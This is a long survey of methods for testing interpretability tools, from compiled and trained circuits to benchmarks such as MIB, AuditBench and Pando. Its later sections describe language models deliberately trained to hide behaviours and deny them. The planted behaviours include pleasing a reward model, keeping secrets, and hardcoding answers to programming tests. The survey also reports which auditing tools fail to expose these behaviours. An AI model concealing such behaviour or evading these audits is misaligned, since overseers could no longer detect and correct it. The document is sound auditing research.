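Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that converts a program into transformer weights without any training. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations a transformer can perform. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads.

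One standard example is a network that calculates, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input "x a x", the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0. An attention head in the second layer then averages the marks up to the current position. The first layer's attention head and the second layer's MLP do nothing.

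Even here, researchers have disagreed about the true circuit. The attention head needs positional information, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. Conmy and colleagues (2023) counted this connection as part of the circuit, and three automatic methods for finding circuits then failed to recover the full circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that positions are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which gives methods that ablate this way no basis for including it. Setting the activation to zero, however, would remove the positional information and break the program. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the kind of ablation the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

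The ground truth for a circuit is therefore incomplete until it specifies an ablation. A method can fail a ground-truth test because it measures something slightly different from what the ground truth describes.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Tracr's weights look nothing like those of a trained model. Each variable has its own dimensions, with none of the superposition that researchers suspect in real models. Gupta and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench to narrow this gap. They assign each variable of a known algorithm to a component of an ordinary transformer and train the transformer towards three goals:

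- It gives the right answers.
- Swapping the activation of an assigned component between two runs has the same effect as swapping the variable in the algorithm.
- Swapping the activation of any other component has no effect.

The second goal is interchange intervention accuracy, used here as a training target instead of a test score. The third goal keeps the network from performing the computation in other components. Gradient descent sets the weights, so they look more natural than compiled ones, but the tester still knows which components matter.

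Mueller and colleagues trained a network in this way to solve the task with two names, then tested how well different methods identified its circuit. Each method ranks every connection by importance, and its score is the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest. The second column gives the same methods' circuit-model distance on GPT-2 small, whose true circuit is unknown. This distance is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better.

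| Method | Known circuit: area under ROC curve | GPT-2: distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patch each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
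| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without performing it. The integrated versions average the gradient over several points between the two runs, which makes the estimate more accurate. A learned mask switches off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's output. The information flow routes method identifies connections where one component's output resembles the next one's input, without any intervention.

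Five methods score almost the same on GPT-2, but their scores on the known circuit range from 0.28 to 0.81. Patching each connection in turn is the most direct method and the best on GPT-2, yet it scores 0.28 on the known circuit, where a random ranking would score about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have suffered from using fewer examples, because it is so slow. But too little data would normally push the score towards 0.5. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so something more systematic probably went wrong.

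The columns come from different networks, and the first covers only one, so the table doesn't prove that faithfulness is a poor guide to the right connections. But it gives no reason to assume that a faithful circuit in GPT-2 consists of the connections it actually uses. Scoring faithfulness on the known circuit as well would test this directly.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The second column comes from a larger comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four tasks (the two-name sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues fixed the pairs of inputs for every intervention because the choice of pairs partly defines the task. They also kept some test data private.

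MIB avoids depending on one circuit size by asking each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to the whole model. With f(k) as the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, it calculates two scores:

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD is closer to zero, its best value, for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. The two metrics can conflict. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 2, CPR would be 2, a high score, but CMD would be 1, which is worse than random.

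Of the original methods, attribution patching integrated over inputs did best on average. Its CMD was 0.04 or less on the two-name sentences in all four models, but 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama. In a public competition later in 2025, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Mondorf and colleagues combined several existing methods by averaging, and *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that their full combination achieved the best CMD and CPR on both the public and private leaderboards.

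On the private data, the combination's CMD scores were between 0.02 and 0.04 and its CPR scores between 1.19 and 2.43. The two sets of scores must come from different circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 means that average faithfulness was 2.43, and CMD would then be at least 1.43. The circuits with the best CPR therefore exaggerate the behaviour instead of reproducing it, so CMD is the more useful score for someone who wants to know how the model works.

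MIB's other half uses interchange interventions to test methods for locating a variable. The table gives IIA at the best layer for two variables: the position of the right answer among four choices, and the carry in addition.

| Method | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% | 84% | 35% | 65% |
| Selected neurons | 80% | 82% | 43% | 58% |
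| Selected principal components | 81% | 83% | 44% | 56% |
| Selected SAE latents | 70% | 67% | 44% | 55% |

"Neurons" here means the plain dimensions of the residual stream. In the last three rows, a trained mask picks whichever neurons, components or latents give the highest IIA, so every method uses information about the algorithm. SAE latents did worse than neurons at locating the answer's position and about equally well at locating the carry. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAEs provide no better units than neurons for this purpose. The result applies to two published sets of SAEs, and information lost in SAE reconstruction could account for part of the gap.

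The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. The methods may have failed to find a carry variable in Gemma, or Gemma may not use one. A leaderboard of trained models cannot distinguish these explanations, because the pencil-and-paper algorithm is only a hypothesis about what Gemma does. Running the same methods on a network built to use a carry variable would show whether they can find one when it exists.

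### Several algorithms for one network

Even a deliberately built network can have more than one correct description. In the three-unit network, the designers intended x to travel through h₃, but Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden units gives the supposedly misleading direction the role of h₃ and makes the other two new units a disconnected and dormant pair. Both descriptions predict every output and the result of every patch. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, but they defend it for GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix dimensions from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

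The ambiguity goes beyond toy cases. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many different algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several circuits. A method that reports a different algorithm from the one the builder had in mind may therefore have found another valid description, so the difference alone doesn't show that the method is wrong.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each program into a transformer and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at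 least 96% accurate, so their answers give almost no evidence of which method they use.

Sun and Toneva's measure compares the networks' activations, allowing for linear transformations. The score is high if the variants of one network are no more similar to each other than to the other network. Networks with the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, and sorting programs averaged only 0.01 with counting programs. The measure tracked the algorithm even when the weights changed, which is a harder test than recovering one circuit from one network. But it can't identify the shared algorithm, and it could help explain one network only if people already understood another.

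When two candidate algorithms do make different predictions, a suitable intervention can separate them. Hu and colleagues recommend writing down which later activations should change after an intervention, and which should stay the same, under each candidate. In the addition example, suppose the copied features might hold either the carry or the exact sum of the units. Copying them from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 would give 32 if they hold the carry, but 37 if they hold the sum of the units, because the last digit would change as well.

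## Models trained to have a known hidden behaviour

A network built around a known algorithm is usually small or does one narrow task, so a measure that works on it may fail on a full-sized language model. Researchers can instead use a model organism, an ordinary language model with a planted behaviour. The test has four steps:

1. Train a model to have a behaviour, such as favouring one country in policy discussions, and train it not to admit this.
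2. Confirm that the model behaves this way and that the original model does not.
3. Give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is.
4. Compare how often investigators identify the behaviour with and without a particular tool.

The difference between the two success rates is the tool's uplift.

### The first auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early test of this kind, which they called an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden motive was to please its reward model (the network that scores a language model's answers during training). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target acquired this motive. It first learned from made-up documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things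 all reward models supposedly like, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

The chocolate was only a symptom, and to win, a team had to find the objective behind it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams did so. But four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helps, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Language-model agents avoid both problems because they can be run many times, with no memory of earlier runs. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) reports that one such agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

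### Activation oracles and models that keep secrets

Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced activation oracles, tested them on models from an earlier study of secret-keeping. Some of these models hint at a secret word without saying it, some answer as though the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it, and others follow an encoded instruction without revealing what it is. The researchers ran each model on prompts that did not get it to reveal its secret, saved the activations, and asked the oracle one direct question about them.

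The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier interpretability methods at identifying the user's gender. But the best black-box method, which has the model continue a user's message that starts with words like "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

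These questions specified what kind of secret to look for, but a real auditor wouldn't know to ask for a secret word. In a test closer to a real audit, the researchers trained six models to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and asked the oracle only to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent read the answer and guessed what was wrong with the model. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as when it used an existing method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, but didn't recognise that the model was misaligned. Five of the six models showed no wider misalignment, so a higher score may have been impossible.

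Karvonen and colleagues also tried to rule out text inversion, in which an oracle answers from text it has recovered. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. An oracle that recovered the name couldn't use it to work out the person's favourite food, because the oracle wasn't trained on these facts. On the open models, oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reached 35%. The oracles therefore extract something beyond the text, but they are usually wrong, and they rarely express doubt because they weren't trained to.

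### Natural-language autoencoders

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) learns without them. It consists of two language models: a verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text z, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error:

error = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

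Both models start as copies of the target model and are first trained on summaries written by Claude, because the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. The trained NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The two models could develop a private code, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanations mean what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the explanations often contain false claims about the text the target model was processing. Deleting a false claim usually harmed reconstruction less than deleting a true one, so false claims can persist through training with little effect on reconstruction. Claims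 were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original auditing game, play it as an agent on the model from Marks and colleagues. To win, the agent's report had to show that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA still won only 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one.

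In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the response, and found references to known reward-model biases. An SAE trained on the same layer had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea linking the habits. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE only if its training data included the made-up documents, so the SAE may only have helped the agents find those documents. The NLA's training data contained none of them, but the NLA started as a copy of a model that had been trained on them.

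Two choices probably made the game easier for the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. That seems fair, since the old rules could reject a correct answer, but it makes the result hard to compare with earlier ones.

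The auditing agents' strategy also affected the results. When the agents could search only the early training data, which included the made-up documents, they did well, and the NLA didn't help. When they could search all the training data, they succeeded less often, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

All these gains were on planted behaviours. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no gains from oracles, NLAs or SAEs on behaviours that arose naturally.

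### AuditBench

Results from a single model organism may depend on its peculiarities, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour has four models because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it (example conversations, or made-up documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

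To confirm that the training had worked, the researchers ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behaviour, and a language model scored the responses. All 56 models showed the behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. The researchers also searched 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviours and found that a mistake in the training data had caused some models to write the user's next message after finishing their own answer. An investigator could easily have reported this as the hidden behaviour, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

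The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can always chat with the target and set its system prompt. In each test it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Each tool's score comes from 896 runs, 16 per target. Allowing ten predictions makes success easier, since a list of common faults will sometimes include the right one, but an agent without a tool has the same advantage.

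| Tool, in addition to chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

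Text completion has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which may reveal things that it wouldn't say as an assistant. This tool did not help by itself. In the version that scored 58.0%, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The gain of 22.5 points therefore comes from combining text completion with automated prompting.

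The five white-box tools were the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped mainly on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting it. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. On models that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools did worse than chat alone.

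Some gains were much larger than the average. For example, one behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to particular laws. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools with generated prompts, so looking inside the model wasn't necessary.

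The comparison also depends on how the researchers set up the tools. The logit lens, SAEs and oracles all used activations from the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. A model that acts oddly only towards Anthropic researchers may have nothing unusual in its activations on such prompts, which could explain why no white-box tool helped to find that behaviour. The black-box tools with generated prompts let the agent suggest topics for the prompts. A fairer comparison would let the agent choose the prompts for the white-box tools too.

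### When evidence doesn't lead to an answer

Some tools in AuditBench produced relevant evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

The first is underuse, as the agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Having a second model write the prompts and run them in bulk probably helped so much because it did this work for the agent.

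A tool can also distract the agent from a strategy that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated them.

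The third cause is that recognising evidence is much easier than working out what it is evidence of. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the known test cases. One of its SAE latents was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is an obvious clue to someone who knows the behaviour. The agents saw this latent but asked general questions about puzzles and code.

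### The elicitation confounder

AuditBench also leaves unclear why an agent with an SAE might succeed more often than one without it. The SAE may reveal something that only the activations contain, or its output may prompt the agent to ask a question that would have drawn out the behaviour anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and control for it by fixing both the number of questions and how much the model's own explanations reveal.

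They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes/no decisions about cars, films or possible policy violations. Every input has ten fields, half of them numbers and half with two possible values. A randomly chosen decision tree, which uses between one and four of the fields, determines the answer. The models differ in how they explain themselves:

- A third learned only to answer, with no explanation.
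- A third learned to add a true explanation, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- A third learned to add a confident false explanation, based on fields that the real rule ignores.

Each investigator gets ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most cases, the output of one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 then writes its best guess at the rule the model follows, and GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of those predictions that are correct.

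Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term contains the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the output adds nothing, this information is zero and the tool can't improve the best predictor. If it adds 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

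In the proof, p is the probability of a "yes" given everything the predictor knows. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|, so the tool's output can raise accuracy by at most the amount it changes p. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in p to the square root above.

A tool can add information without improving accuracy. Suppose p is 0.9 and the tool's output moves it to either 0.8 or 1.0, equally often. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, so accuracy stays at 90%. The theorem also assumes a perfect predictor. A real investigator may benefit from a tool that adds no information, if the tool does reasoning the investigator would have got wrong.

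### One planted rule from input to prediction

One of the car models follows the simplest kind of rule, which is to answer "yes" if the car is used. It gave no explanations in training. One of its ten inputs describes a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, eight seats and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259, and the model answers "yes".

When asked for a reason, the model produces nothing after "because". The logit lens shows "yes" among the top words from the middle layers onward, but not what the answer depends on. The highest-scoring SAE latents in the first layer are described as relating to the structure of code. Relevance patching (RelP), a gradient method, scores each field for its influence on the answer. It gives condition 7.85 and price 6.82, and no other field scores above 4.80. The gap between condition and price is small on this input, but the investigator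 can check each idea against nine other inputs. If it concludes that the model says "yes" to used cars, it will predict "no" for a new black BMW at $50,000, which matches the planted rule.

The ten examples are nearly enough without a tool. If half the answers are "yes", an irrelevant field with two values has only a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers or all their opposites. For a numerical field, the chance is about 2%, because the investigator can also choose the threshold. Investigators without a tool therefore reached 94.4% accuracy on one-field rules, which left little room for improvement with RelP (96.6%). On two-field rules, RelP raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%.

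### Gradients helped and other readouts did not

The table gives average accuracy in percent over all four sizes of rule.

| Given to the investigator with the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
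| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues turned each method's output into a score for every two-valued field in the car models. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores they could explain by knowing only which field was scored, and how much more by also knowing whether the planted rule used that field.

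| Method | Share explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.555 |
| Ordinary gradients | 0.053 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.023 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The logit lens gives some fields higher scores than others whether or not they affect the decision. SAEs have a similar problem when researchers rank latents by activity. In one version, descriptions of active latents mentioned a car's condition about 110 times when the rule ignored it and 123 times when the rule used it. The descriptions never mentioned colour. These methods show that the model processes information about a car, but an auditor needs to know which parts of that information change the answer.

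The evidence against SAEs is weaker than the table suggests. A latent counted towards a field only if its description mentioned that field, so useful latents with poor descriptions were missed. In AxBench, bad labels caused most of the SAEs' shortfall in detecting concepts. The SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned versions. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning should have kept the models closer to the original, but it didn't help. Zhong and colleagues did not train new SAEs on the fine-tuned models, so the mismatch may still have affected the results.

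The task also suits gradients unusually well, because the goal is to find which inputs affect the output, and a gradient measures exactly that. An investigator who could choose the inputs could learn much the same thing by changing one field at a time, without access to the model's internals. Pando doesn't allow this, so its results may overstate the advantage of gradients in a real audit.

Some of the gain from gradients may come from helping GPT-5.1 to reason. Zhong and colleagues tested a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among the rest. Without using any information from inside the model, it scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with false explanations, where RelP scored 78.7%. The program has an advantage because it is built to consider only decision trees, and the rule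 is one. Even so, the examples evidently contain information that GPT-5.1 fails to use.

### A failed tool or a failed investigator

If a tool doesn't improve investigators' success rate at finding the hidden behaviour, its output may not contain the answer, or the investigators may have missed it. Researchers can't tell which from the success rate alone, but they can by comparing the tool's output directly with the known behaviour before any investigator sees it.

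Pando makes this comparison for some of its tools. RelP's scores separate relevant from irrelevant fields well, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.79 for every field, while the SAE scores are at chance. A second check compares the fields in the investigator's written rule with the true ones. On models without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points.

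The loss is greatest for rules with four fields, where RelP raised the F1 score from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree that tests four fields has 15 branching points, and ten examples aren't enough to determine what happens at each one. RelP supplied useful information, but even a perfect investigator might not have been able to complete the rule.

The models with true explanations serve as a positive control. Reading the explanations raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, so the investigator can use good information in plain words, though perhaps not in every format. The circuit-tracing output was so long that the researchers cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and they didn't score it directly against the planted rule. Its poor result could therefore be due to either the method or GPT-5.1.

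Another approach is to keep the tool and improve the investigator. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent try 78 versions of the investigator over about 25 hours, starting from one that already used gradients. The best version had better prompts and presented the data more compactly, but its predictions were only 1 to 2 points more accurate than those of the standard RelP investigator. The agent also tried SAE latents, attention weights and other sources of information, but none helped.

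AuditBench separates the two kinds of failure differently. In one check, a language model that has been told the hidden behaviour judges whether each piece of a tool's output is strong evidence for it. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that also runs the investigator agent, reads all the output at once and makes ten predictions. If a tool passes the first check but fails the second, its output contains the evidence but Haiku can't draw the right conclusion from it. If a tool passes both and the agent still fails, the agent probably didn't use the tool or followed a false lead.

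The first check is open to hindsight bias, since a judge who knows the answer may see clues in the output that would mean nothing to someone who doesn't. To measure this bias, the same judge could look for the behaviour in output from the original Llama model, which was never trained to have it.

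## How the training of the test model changes the result

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data that is mostly about that behaviour. A flaw that nobody planted would more likely come from ordinary training, where the relevant examples are scattered among many others. If narrow training leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, a tool can succeed on a test model by detecting those traces and still fail on the models people use.

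### Readable traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They ran the original model and the trained one on the same 10,000 passages of general text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

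δ = average of (h_trained − h_original)

If a model had changed only in how it responds to mentions of cake, δ should contain almost no information about cakes, because hardly any of the passages are about baking.

They interpreted δ using the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts δ at the end of a prompt that repeats each word, so the model's next token tends to name what the vector represents. For steering, they added a multiple of δ to the trained model's activations while it answered 20 everyday requests.

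The traces were often obvious. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Under steering, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist became "a cozy cat coffee". The researchers examined 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the kind of organism, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training topic.

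An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts of δ, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts of δ, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readouts, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

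These traces seem specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and training for a specialist field fell in between. The effects of narrow training also dominated those of chat training. When Minder and colleagues compared the model organisms with models that had not yet had any chat training, δ included the effects of both kinds of training, but the agent did about as well as before.

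Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing "cake" on every input. To test this, they reset the part of each activation that lies along δ to its value in the original model, patching a single direction as Makelov and colleagues did. All three models in the test then predicted their own training documents less well. Two of them predicted general text better, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a Gemma model, predicted general text slightly less well, but resetting unrelated directions had about the same effect.

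### Weaker traces or weaker behaviour

An obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text. Even the smallest addition made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of documents and web text, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 on any of the models.

In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the traces disappeared at the smallest addition, but the model also became less likely to treat the false facts as true. A fainter trace may therefore mean only that the behaviour itself is weaker.

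To test whether training affects a tool's success rate, a tester has to compare models that show the behaviour equally often. Suppose a tool identifies a behaviour in 60% of attempts on one model and 30% on another. If the first model shows the behaviour on 80% of relevant prompts and the second on 40%, the gap may come from that difference in frequency rather than from how the models were trained.

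### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues built this control into a set of 61 model organisms. They planted three harmless behaviours: repeating eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used two small base models, Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have published all of its training data. For each behaviour they compared seven training methods:

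- conversations that show the behaviour, either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data;
- made-up documents that convey the behaviour indirectly, alone or mixed;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, alone or mixed;
- integrated DPO, in which they repeated OLMo's own preference training on about 378,000 pairs after altering or adding fewer than 2.5% of them.

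Integrated DPO comes closest to how a model might pick up a flaw in practice. The other six methods start from a finished model.

The researchers then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a fresh student model learns from a teacher model's answers. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated data.

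The researchers matched the models by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training until the models showed the behaviour at similar rates. They measured each rate as the share of 435 answers to relevant prompts in which a language-model judge found the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Ordinary OLMo | OLMo after training, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
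| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

Nearly all the rates are within six percentage points of the rate for integrated DPO. The match for Italian food is looser than this suggests. Ordinary OLMo already favours Italian food in 3.0% of answers, so one method added 6.2 points and another 11.5, nearly twice as much. (Each rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the real gap may be smaller.)

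Two further checks tested whether the models revealed the behaviour when given unrelated prompts. In the first, the models in the main comparison showed the behaviour in at most 1.0% of answers. In the second, an investigator saw only the models' normal answers to unrelated requests and rarely guessed the behaviour, except with OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents. The researchers left all the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

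### The spread between training methods

Even with matched rates, some models were far easier to interpret than others. The table shows logit-lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The lens decodes the difference between the trained model's activations and those of an earlier OLMo checkpoint. The score is the total probability of the submarine-related tokens among the lens's top 100 tokens.

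| Training method | Behaviour rate | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentions submarines most often is the hardest to read. One layer earlier, the highest score is about 30 times the lowest, but the model trained on conversations alone drops from the highest score to the lowest. Two researchers who each tested a different one of these layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which training method hides a behaviour best.

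For the activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues used prompts unrelated to the behaviours and asked only for a general description of the activation differences. An investigator read the descriptions and guessed the behaviour.

| Models | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
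| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO teachers (alone or mixed) | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated-DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Activation oracles look nearly useless when tested only on integrated-DPO models, but fairly good when their results are averaged over all the directly trained models. Steering also did badly on integrated DPO, which ranked last or second-last among the training methods for nearly every behaviour and base model. The logit lens was an exception on Italian food. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model.

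The Jacobian lens gave results similar to the logit lens's, partly because the two are identical at the last layer. SAEs did worst. The researchers estimated a noise floor by scoring models for a behaviour they lacked, and only one of 12 Gemma models scored above it (0.062 against 0.057). The floor was meant to be exceeded by one null score in 20, so on average about 0.6 of 12 models would exceed it by chance.

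The students may be hard to read because they learn from the teacher's ordinary style of writing, while the teacher learned from text that was unusual for it. But distillation doesn't always make students hard to read. Oracles read students comparatively well when the teacher had no extra training and showed the behaviour only because of an instruction in its prompt. These teachers also showed the behaviour on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, which may be why their students were easier to read.

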